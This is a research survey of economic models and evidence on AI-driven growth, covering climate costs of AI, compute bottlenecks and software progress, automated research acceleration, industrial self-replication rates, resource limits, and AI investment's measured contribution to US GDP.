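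Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, let AI raise output but do not include electricity as a separate input. They extend DICE, a model in which economic activity causes emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming reduces output. In their version, DICE-AI, investment builds AI capital, which speeds up productivity growth and automates more tasks. AI capital causes more emissions than other capital because data centres use so much energy. AI also helps other industries cut emissions and people adapt to a warmer climate.

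The study compares two futures under weak climate policy:

| In 2100 | Without AI | AI like earlier computers and the internet | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per person | 1.8% a year | 2.1% a year | 4.1% a year |
| Emissions (billion tonnes of CO₂ a year) | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Extra warming | | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Share of AI's economic gains lost to climate costs | | about a fifth | about a quarter |

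An optimal carbon tax would reduce the losses to about 4% of the gains in the slower future and 1% in the faster one. In the model, climate policy also makes AI a more attractive investment, because AI brings larger gains when the economy is less damaged. In the faster future, keeping warming below 2°C raises the best level of AI investment in 2100 from 5.1% of output to 12.7%.

These results suggest that climate damage from powering AI would reduce AI's benefits but not cancel them, even with little effort to cut emissions. The results depend heavily on how polluting AI's electricity will be many decades from now. In the faster future, computing adds 40 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year by 2100, more than a hundred times what the IEA expects from all data centres in 2035. Emissions would be far lower if most new electricity came from solar and other clean sources.

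Neither scenario comes close to explosive growth, and even in the faster one, growth doesn't reach 4.1% until the end of the century. DICE-AI represents energy only through its emissions, so a planner in the model can add any amount of AI capital without waiting for turbines or grid connections.

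## Whether better software can make up for scarce chips

Because chips and electricity are scarce, the world's stock of AI computing power will probably grow only about 1.8-fold a year between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, down from 3.3-fold recently. Better software could make up for the slowdown, since developing a new algorithm doesn't require building a factory. Forethought's researchers think this could let software improve especially fast once AI can do the research. In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, growth keeps accelerating when AI does all software research and only 5% of the tasks in other sectors.

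But software research also needs chips, because researchers test ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10% for the final training of models it released. A chip shortage could therefore slow improvements in software.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

AI may soon supply enormous amounts of research labour, such as thinking up ideas, writing code and interpreting results. How much that helps depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and the compute used for experiments. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are substitutes, and extra researchers can get by with fewer or smaller experiments by choosing and designing them better. Below 1, they are complements, and many of the new ideas go untested until more chips are available.

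Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means if AI does AI research on a fixed stock of chips. In their model,

yearly gain in software quality = θ × A^φ × (research effort)^λ,

where A is software quality, θ is a constant, φ measures how past progress affects further gains, and λ measures how much extra effort adds. With complements, research effort has a ceiling, so progress can accelerate only if φ is above 1. In that case a fixed number of human researchers could already have produced an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. With substitutes, φ + λ only has to exceed 1, and some studies suggest that it might.

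To estimate the elasticity, they looked at what AI companies did as chips became cheaper relative to researchers. They collected wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. That gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If companies keep their costs down, then

ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant,

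so the slope of the line through the data is the elasticity σ.

Whitfill and Wu fitted the data in two ways. In the baseline version, researchers combine their labour with raw compute. In the other version, they need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, so each experiment uses more compute as those models grow. The two versions give opposite answers:

| Data used | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
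|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different measure of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

The answers differ because the price of a computing operation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If researchers need only raw compute, companies were shifting towards the input that had become cheaper, as they would if compute could replace researchers' work. But the largest models grew so fast that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If researchers need experiments at that scale, companies spent more on them because they could not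 do without them.

We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's compute that year suggests a very different ratio. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true one stayed constant, but it probably changed. The second version depends most on this assumption, which fixes the number of near-frontier experiments. The first version is also uncertain. Whitfill and Wu say their checks gave qualitatively similar results, but changing how they measured compute prices lowered the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1.

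### Software gains that came with scale

An earlier study estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain by removing well-known improvements from a small model and measuring how much more computation it then needed. Most improvements had less than a twofold effect. Combined with the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use, the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient. The total was still below 100-fold after the researchers added published estimates for improvements they had not tested.

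Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in large models. When Gundlach and colleagues required better performance, which takes more computation, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023 training runs, they estimate that the switch to early transformers made training 352 times as efficient. A better balance between model size and training data added a further 3.7-fold gain, which also grows with scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain that the researchers can account for. For training runs of only 10^16 operations, the total gain over the period could be as low as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's Law would bring in ten years.

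Measured software progress can therefore continue without new ideas. If a company trains the same modern design with more compute each year, its margin over the LSTM will grow by about 63% a year. The margin would stop growing if compute stopped growing.

The extrapolation is long, since the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The study also stops at 2023, before companies began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Software progress may also depend less on scale than the past suggests. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected ever larger runs. In a long shortage, companies would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university researchers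 already do. That would probably soften a slowdown. But companies short of chips would still miss some discoveries, because an improvement that works best at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test.

### Forecasts of AI's abilities under a compute slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much slower growth in compute would delay AI progress. They measure AI's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if AI can complete it with a given reliability. In their model, software improves only through experiments, so extra research labour makes no difference. The time horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth also halves the time horizon's growth. When they add human researchers, whose numbers keep growing as before, halving compute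 growth still slows the time horizon's growth by about 45%.

OpenAI projects that growth in its compute will slow from about 2028. Under those projections, the model predicts that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the past trend implies. The second delay is longer because AI has further to go to reach 80% reliability, so more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown.

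These dates already look too late. The forecast started from a time horizon that doubled every seven months. METR now estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on its newer, harder tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). At that pace, models would reach a working month of about 167 hours in under ten months, and at half that pace they would reach it by mid-2028.

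The faster pace is also evidence against the model. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that research labour has sped up recently while compute growth has not. If progress were strictly proportional to compute growth, the time horizon should not have started doubling almost twice as fast. Companies may have found better uses for their compute, such as reinforcement learning, but that would also be software making up for chips. A compute slowdown would probably still delay AI, though by less than the model implies.

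### When progress would sustain its own acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much AI must help with research for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human staff. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. A point is a small step: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Among past models, tenfold more training compute brought about 15 points, so one point took about 17% more compute. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

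return to research × gain in research productivity per point × 6.5 > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, meaning that 1% more research effort eventually makes software 1% more efficient, because research effort and software efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. AI gains 6.5 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of software efficiency.

Suppose each additional point makes research 15% more productive. Software then becomes about 15% more efficient, which adds about one more point (0.15 × 6.5), and the process repeats. If each point raises productivity by less than 15%, each round adds less than the one before.

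The current value comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a 2026 survey Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is a compound gain of 9% per point. To average 15% per point, productivity would have had to rise about ninefold.

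The fourfold figure is the engineers' own estimate and is probably too high. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, and even a twofold gain is only about 4% a point. Engineers' productivity also overstates the effect on research as a whole, which needs compute as well as labour. But an average over 16 points hides a rising trend. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19%, well above the threshold.

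The threshold is just as uncertain, because estimates of software progress range widely. The table keeps growth in research effort at threefold a year:

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Basis for the estimate | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, the largest training runs | 18% |
| 3-fold | The study behind the 22,000-fold figure | 15% |
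| 10-fold | A 2026 estimate that includes later stages of training | 7% |

Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster and software progress has not sped up to match, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. Comparing 9% with 15% therefore gives weak evidence that progress is below the threshold, although the rising trend is clearer.

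Crossing the threshold might do little for the wider economy at first. AI could get much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the results, without getting better as quickly at other work. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. Epoch AI has found that recent acceleration in AI's abilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics.

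### Faster progress at Anthropic

The newest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which staff spent eleven weeks at the company interviewing employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Across all developers' models, the speed-up is only 1.4-fold.

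Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Crossing it requires progress at twice the fastest earlier pace, with AI as a plausible cause. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

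Davidson concludes that the strongest versions of the bottleneck argument are wrong, since research labour has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress without faster growth in compute. A rough calculation supports him. If software used to supply half of AI's progress and growing compute the other half, and AI's help with research raised the total pace 1.8-fold, then software progress must have become about 2.6 times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.5 and spending split evenly between labour and compute, even unlimited research labour could only have doubled the pace of software progress. At the low end of METR's range, however, software progress needed to speed up only about 1.5-fold, which the same elasticity allows. Davidson still considers it plausible that a shortage of compute for experiments will slow research later.

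### Research that must happen in sequence

Even with plenty of compute, a million AI researchers may not make progress a thousand times as fast as a thousand would. Doubling a factory's workers and machines can double its output, but two research teams that make the same discovery have produced only one. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard growth models understate how strict this limit can be. In these models, doubling the number of researchers can less than double the speed of progress, but with enough researchers, progress can still be arbitrarily fast.

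Trammell gives two reasons to doubt this for AI research. First, training runs and experiments contain steps that must wait for earlier ones. Extra chips can run more experiments at once but can't shorten that sequence. If such steps take up half of a project's time, unlimited extra researchers can at most halve its length. Second, researchers must divide up the work, learn from each other's results and avoid duplication. AI researchers have some advantages here, because a new copy needs no training and can read every experiment log, but copies of one model tend to share its blind spots.

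Better tools, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents, raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how fast these tools improve:

- If they keep pace with the growing research workforce, the limit makes no difference.
- If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology itself, progress still explodes, but later.
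- If they improve only fast enough to support steady growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

Hardly anyone has measured how fast these tools improve. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem and a fixed time to solve it. In a related METR experiment, described by Cunningham and colleagues, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while spending on human researchers kept producing improvements for longer. The agents may have run out of easy improvements rather than reached the limit of what working in parallel could add, but in either case extra compute for running them brought little further progress.

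### More work from the chips already installed

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes AI's capability, the range of research tasks it can do, from its efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute. With a fixed stock of chips and a fixed human staff, acceleration lasts only if both improve fast enough. If AI takes on no new tasks, the tasks left to people hold research back. If it takes on new tasks but becomes no more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work. Tadepalli finds that efficiency is the more likely obstacle. By his estimate, doubling research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling required. Acceleration sustains itself in 49% of his simulations, but he warns against reading this figure as a probability. His model also leaves out compute for experiments, so it cannot show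 whether a shortage of that compute would stop the acceleration.

More efficient software can raise output even if progress never accelerates, because it lets the chips already installed run more digital workers. Tadepalli gives most weight to an estimate, based on the prices of a small set of open models, that better software alone cuts the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science about 3.2-fold a year. A year of such progress would add about as much AI work as growth in the stock of chips has recently added each year.

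Tadepalli's combined estimate, which also uses data on training, is about 2.5-fold a year. The table shows how much more of today's AI work the world's chips could do at the end of 2030 than at the end of 2026. In one of its two cases the stock of computing power grows tenfold, and in the other it grows fourfold, which is the low end of what the IEA's electricity forecast implies.

| Software efficiency | Tenfold more computing power | Fourfold more computing power |
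|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 10 times | 4 times |
| Half the recent pace (1.6-fold a year) | 63 times | 25 times |
| Recent pace (2.5-fold a year) | 400 times | 160 times |

Even if the chip shortage halved the pace of software progress, better software would multiply AI work about sixfold over the four years. If software kept improving at its recent pace, it would make up for the slower growth in chips several times over.

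These figures cover only work that AI can already do. By Jones and Tonetti's calculations, large gains in output require AI to take on new tasks. Better software can help with this too, but taking on new tasks depends more on large training runs and experiments. The first AI able to do a new job also usually needs more compute to run than later ones. A chip shortage would therefore do more to limit the range of jobs AI can perform than the amount of work it does in jobs it has already learned.

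## How fast automated industry could multiply itself

If AI and robots could do every job, workers would no longer be scarce. Growth would depend on how quickly machines could make more machines, along with the mines, power plants and buildings that machines need. Industry's doubling time is how long it takes to produce a second set of all these things. Industry would grow about a thousandfold in a decade if it doubled every year, but only fourfold if it doubled every five years.

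Two studies estimate that automated industry could double in roughly one year with present technology. Both assume that full automation is already in place and concern physical output, which could grow much faster than GDP.

### What industry needs to copy itself

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, made the more detailed estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He started from the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which show what each of 398 industries buys from the others to make a dollar's worth of output. He added official figures on each industry's equipment and buildings and how fast they wear out. A steel mill, for example, uses up ore, coal and electricity every day, but it also needs furnaces that another industry builds and replaces.

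Binder then used a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest growth these industries could sustain if they reinvested everything they made. In this scenario, every industry grows at the same rate, so none runs short of supplies from the others. Such an economy makes far more machinery and metal than today's does, and very few consumer goods.

Robots and chips take the place of workers. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000, works around the clock and so replaces about four full-time workers, and that controlling it takes 10^15 operations a second. At $30 an hour, the body would earn back its cost in six weeks. In the table, each row adds an assumption to the rows above it:

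| Assumption | Growth in a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free and factories keep today's hours | 84% | 1.1 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 75% | 1.2 years |
| Factories run day and night, stopping only for maintenance | 120% | 0.9 years |
| Raw materials cost more and construction takes time | 80% | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 38% | 2.2 years |

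The method has a good record when the economy changes modestly. Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that the economist Wassily Leontief used such tables in 1945 to project America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. But the American economy changed far less in those five years than it would in Binder's calculation.

Present methods may also be poorly suited to an economy with cheap robots. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that better-suited methods would shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months. Some of these are older methods. A 1947 steel mill, for example, needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne, which would be an advantage if robots were cheap. The four-to-eight-month estimate is less certain because he could compare only 97 of the 398 industries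 with their earlier versions.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) arrives at about a year through two shorter calculations. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it would take about two years to produce value equal to that of its capital. Forethought expects round-the-clock work and better management by AI to cut this to a year or less. The second calculation starts with a $100,000 robot that does the work of six labourers earning $40,000 a year each, and so would pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years because new robots would need new factories, then shortens it again because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

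The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it looks. Forethought credits the idea for its first calculation to Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt, whose earlier work contributed to Binder's study. Both studies also value machines and their output at today's prices, which full automation would change.

Forethought expects growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. Judging by other industries, it thinks the number of robots would have to double between one and five times for their growth rate to double. It suggests that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, citing rats, which can double in number in about six weeks, and fruit flies, which can do so in days. These examples show that physics allows such speeds, but they give little indication of when industry could reach them.

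### How construction time lowers growth

In a hypothetical economy with 200 machines and 100 factory buildings, half the machines work in the buildings and make 100 new machines a year, while the other half put up 50 new buildings a year. These additions equal half the existing stock of each. If new machines and buildings start work as soon as they are ready, compounding raises growth to 65% over a year, and the economy doubles in 17 months.

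Now suppose each building takes T years to come into use. The highest growth rate g that the economy can sustain is the solution of

g + 2g² × e^(gT) = 1.

The first term is the share of machines that make other machines, and the second is the share that work on buildings.

| Construction time | Growth rate g | Machines working on buildings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 50% | 17 months |
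| 1 year | 0.43 | 57% | 19 months |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 62% | 22 months |
| 4 years | 0.31 | 69% | 27 months |

If buildings take two years to complete, the economy has to start 2.1 buildings for every one it finishes, because it will be 2.1 times as large when they open. Construction therefore needs more machines, which leaves fewer to make new machines.

Delays also reduce the benefit of better technology. If every machine and building could produce twice as much, the growth rate would double from 0.5 to 1 if there were no delay, but would rise only from 0.38 to 0.63 if there were a two-year delay.

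Binder assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Because materials go into a building gradually, an average delay of six months means construction takes about a year. Most factories today take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. When he later gave each industry its own delay, including extra time to get chip factories working, the growth rate hardly changed.

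But those later figures are based on the assumptions that AI eliminates permitting time and that builders match the fastest projects on record. They also leave out order backlogs, on the grounds that a backlog for turbines or transformers reflects the length of the queue rather than the time needed to make each unit. That is reasonable for an economy that has already adjusted to fast growth, but at the start, queues would cause a large part of the delay.

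### Starting from today's factories and robots

Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery to double in a year, even with free labour. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder simulates a shift from making consumer goods to making machinery, while keeping people's consumption at least at its present level. He uses energy production to track the size of the economy, because every industry needs energy and power plants take a lot of capital to build.

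Energy production doubles in 4.3 years, and again in another 2.3, if factories run day and night, new capital takes half a year to come into use and the economy reinvests half its output. Growth averages about 17% a year during the first doubling and 35% a year during the second. Even after full automation, energy production might therefore take more than four years to start growing by 30% a year. If the economy reinvests only 30% of its output and new capital takes a full year to come into use, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

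Forethought reported in 2025 that the world had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, and that the latest doubling in the number of robots of all kinds had taken six years. Growing from 100,000 robots to 20 million takes between seven and eight doublings, or about 15 years at two years per doubling and 46 years at six. In Binder's simulation, the number of robots doubles roughly every six months and passes 20 million after about four years. Such fast growth is possible because the existing economy supplies parts and factories, so the first robots do not have to build everything themselves.

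Binder compares his simulation's result with Epoch AI's estimate that industry could make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged. The figures are broadly similar, but he acknowledges that his simulation leaves out the time needed to open the first robot factories.

A small initial investment delays growth more than it lowers the eventual growth rate. In a simpler calculation, Binder finds that output would double in about five years if investors put 13% of GDP into automated industry, and in about twelve years if they put in 0.1%.

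Human workers could help in the meantime. Forethought estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold if AI directed people's manual work: twofold from more productive workers, threefold from better-run companies and twofold from office workers moving to manual jobs. The threefold gain assumes that average companies can catch up with the best. Binder's third part uses evidence that better management, research, software and education explain only about a third of the productivity gap between factories. Much of the rest reflects prices, location and measurement errors, so the tenfold estimate looks too high.

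### Whether chips would slow the robots

Binder doubts that chip production would hold back automated industry for long. Chips are a small part of the capital that industry needs, and companies can compensate for slow construction by starting more factories. He adds that he has not studied the question in detail and that his calculation could miss a bottleneck within a larger industry.

That concern is justified, because input-output tables describe whole industries and so do not show that one company makes every EUV machine. Building more chip factories also works only if construction starts years before the robots need the chips.

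In the study, if factories keep today's hours, making robot bodies ten times as expensive and requiring ten times as much computing lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to just over two. But Binder also says in his article that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly.

The number of chips needed depends on how much computation each robot needs. At 10^15 operations a second, 20 million robots would need 20 million H100s, half the stock projected for the end of 2026. At 10^17 operations a second, they would need 2 billion, which the world may not have until the early 2030s. In that case, chips would limit the number of working robots even if robot bodies were cheap.

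### When land, minerals or energy cannot expand

Industry can make more chips and robots, but not more land or ore. Trammell and Korinek show that a fixed resource eventually stops growth if the elasticity of substitution between it and everything else is below 1. If the elasticity is above 1, the resource matters less and less because machines can replace it well enough.

Suppose a fixed resource earns 5% of income and the economy multiplies all its other inputs:

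| Elasticity of substitution | Output after a tenfold increase | Output after a hundredfold increase | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1 | 8.9 | 79 | No limit |
| 2 | 9.3 | 91 | No limit |

Output could still grow twentyfold, or just over four doublings, at an elasticity of 0.5, but it could barely double at 0.2. Trammell and Korinek do not expect a hard limit soon, partly because the share of income going to natural resources is not clearly rising. Rare-earth metals are also spread thinly through much of the Earth's crust, so industry can extract more of them if it has enough energy.

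As the economy grew, industry would have to mine poorer copper ore, but aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. According to Binder, mined ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. An economy ten times as large would have to mine ore with only about 0.15%, which would take 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of copper. Below about 0.1%, the copper atoms are bound up in ordinary rock, and extracting them takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium is abundant, and an aluminium cable is thicker than a copper one that carries the same current but weighs half as much. Binder estimates that scarcer metals would lower the growth rate only from 0.79 to about 0.77 over the first several doublings.

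Oil is a tighter limit. The world has already extracted about half of its recoverable oil, and building an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. Binder estimates that replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years at today's costs.

Economies have escaped such a limit before. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes research on Britain's Industrial Revolution, when population, wages and the capital stock all grew quickly after 1750. Land rents stayed almost flat, even though this growth should have made land scarce and rents soar. This was probably because coal and steam power replaced energy from crops, wood and animals, so the economy needed less land. New technology can therefore make a resource easier to replace, but it may not do so in time.

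### Whether the models reach too far

In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated a 10% to 33% chance that shortages of land, energy or capital would prevent economic growth of 30% a year if AI could do nearly all work. They estimated a 1% to 10% chance that fundamental physical laws would prevent it.

They first estimated a 40% chance that a shortage would limit growth before it sped up tenfold. They based this on a single case, in which growth had sped up about thirtyfold since early farming before slow population growth became the main limit. They then lowered the estimate because land and energy leave plenty of room for growth. Cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land, so even if output needed land in proportion, it could grow about 67-fold, enough for 16 years at 30% a year.

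Erdil and Besiroglu's case on capital is weaker. They note that China's economy long grew by about 10% a year and once reached about 15%, so 30% would be only twice that peak. Samuel Hammond objects in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) that China started from a much lower base. The two-sector example also shows why doubling the growth rate can require much more than double the productivity when construction is slow. Overall, Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do nearly every task.

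In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate from the same year, Clancy and Besiroglu disagreed about how to judge such bottlenecks. Besiroglu argued that a resource can stop fast growth only if the economy cannot do without it, even advanced technology cannot replace it, and nobody can increase its supply about tenfold. EUV machines come close to meeting all three conditions for about a decade. At the 20% annual growth now expected, their number would take more than 12 years to rise tenfold. AI that could do all the work at ASML and its suppliers might shorten that time.

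The economist Matt Clancy thought many small obstacles would matter more than any single resource. Crops take time to grow, experiments take time to run, and new buildings need permits. He gave a 10% to 20% chance that advanced AI would raise growth to at least ten times its past rate for a decade, while Besiroglu gave 65%. Clancy also distrusted any model applied so far outside the conditions it was built to explain.

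Hammond similarly doubts that anyone can know how output would scale with capital in an economy many times larger than today's. In the simplest model with full automation, output is proportional to capital raised to the power α. If α is exactly 1, growth continues at a steady rate. If α is slightly lower, growth fades, and if it is slightly higher, output becomes infinite. Hammond expects AI to speed up growth only temporarily.

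A slightly lower α matters less over a decade than in the very long run. If α is 0.95, a hundredfold increase in capital would lower the growth rate by only about a fifth. If it is 0.68, the lowest value that Erdil and Besiroglu think could allow explosive growth, the growth rate would fall by about three quarters unless new ideas offset the decline. Nobody has measured α in a fully automated economy, so Hammond's doubt is still reasonable.

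Hammond also asks who would buy all the output, since people have limited time to enjoy what they own. Binder answers that if an economy reinvested half its output, what people received would still double every 20 months. He adds that countries and companies would keep investing to avoid falling behind their rivals. He does not convert his results into GDP because full automation would make manufactured goods extremely cheap, and GDP could then grow much more slowly than the number of machines because of the cost disease.

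## What AI investment has done to GDP so far, and what it implies

AI adds to GDP in two stages. A data centre counts as output while people are building it, even if nobody ever uses it. The work AI does there counts later, when customers pay for it or companies produce more with its help. Growth models try to forecast this later effect, but most of AI's measured contribution so far has come from construction and equipment.

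### Why imported chips add little to American output

Suppose an American company spends $100 million on a data centre. It pays $40 million to American builders and electricians and $60 million for chips and servers made in Asia. The national accounts record this as follows:

| | Investment | Imports | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building work | +$40 million | | +$40 million |
| Chips and servers | +$60 million | −$60 million | $0 |
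| Whole project | +$100 million | −$60 million | +$40 million |

Imports don't reduce what the country produces, even though they "are a subtraction in the calculation of GDP" (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). The subtraction only removes foreign work already included in the investment figure. This is a simplification, because part of the price of a chip made in Taiwan pays American designers such as Nvidia.

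Investment adds to GDP growth only when it rises from one year to the next. If the company builds an identical data centre the following year, it adds another $40 million to GDP but nothing to growth, because it added the same amount the year before.

The finished data centre can add to GDP for longer. If households pay $30 million a year for its AI services, that spending counts in GDP every year, wherever the chips came from. If a law firm buys the services instead, they are an input to the firm's own work, not a final product, so GDP rises only if the firm gets more done or its staff do useful work elsewhere.

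### Five companies' spending

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add it up for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure ($ billion) | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
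| Relative to US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

The comparison with GDP is rough because the totals are worldwide and include things like Amazon's warehouses. For scale, American investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s.

The forecast for 2026 is already a little low. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that the four largest spenders, not counting Oracle, now plan to spend $720–740 billion. Oracle's $65 billion would bring the total to about $800 billion. The four spent $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and Fitzgerald expects them to spend about $1 trillion in 2027.

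### AI's share of recent growth

Economists' estimates of how much of American growth in 2025 came from AI investment range from none to nearly all. Gizmodo gives three. The Harvard economist Jason Furman attributed 92% of growth in the first half of the year to AI investment. Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, put its contribution for the whole year at "basically zero". The third estimate comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, where Rubinton and Patro (2026) study the investment boom in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*.

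Newer estimates disagree just as much. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve Board staff calculation for early 2026. An estimate by Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, covers the year to the second quarter. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), by Menzie Chinn, compares AI investment with AI imports in the third quarter.

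| Period | AI's share of US growth | Who estimated it | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 92% | Furman | Investment in information-processing equipment and software |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 39% | St. Louis Fed | The same, plus research and data-centre construction |
| All of 2025 | About zero | Goldman Sachs | AI investment |
| First quarter of 2026 | 35% (0.73 of 2.1 points) | Federal Reserve Board staff | Software, data centres, power and computers, after imports |
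| Year to second quarter of 2026 | 44–50% | ING | Technology investment before imports |
| Third quarter of 2026 | About zero | Chinn | Computers and software, minus imported computers and chips |

Imports explain much of the disagreement. Federal Reserve staff calculate that net imports of computers and parts took 0.45 percentage points off growth. Without that subtraction, AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 points instead of 0.73. Chinn's figure is probably too low for AI as a whole because it leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which uses mostly American labour. These estimates suggest that AI investment has recently supplied between almost none and a third of American growth.

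These shares also depend on how fast the whole economy grows. If AI investment adds 0.7 points, that is 70% of growth in a year when the economy grows by 1% and 18% in a year when it grows by 4%.

The national accounts for the third quarter of 2026 can support both views. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, revised up from a first estimate of 3.4%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision partly to stronger AI investment. But Chinn calculates that imports of computers and chips roughly offset the investment in computers and software.

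### What would have happened without the boom

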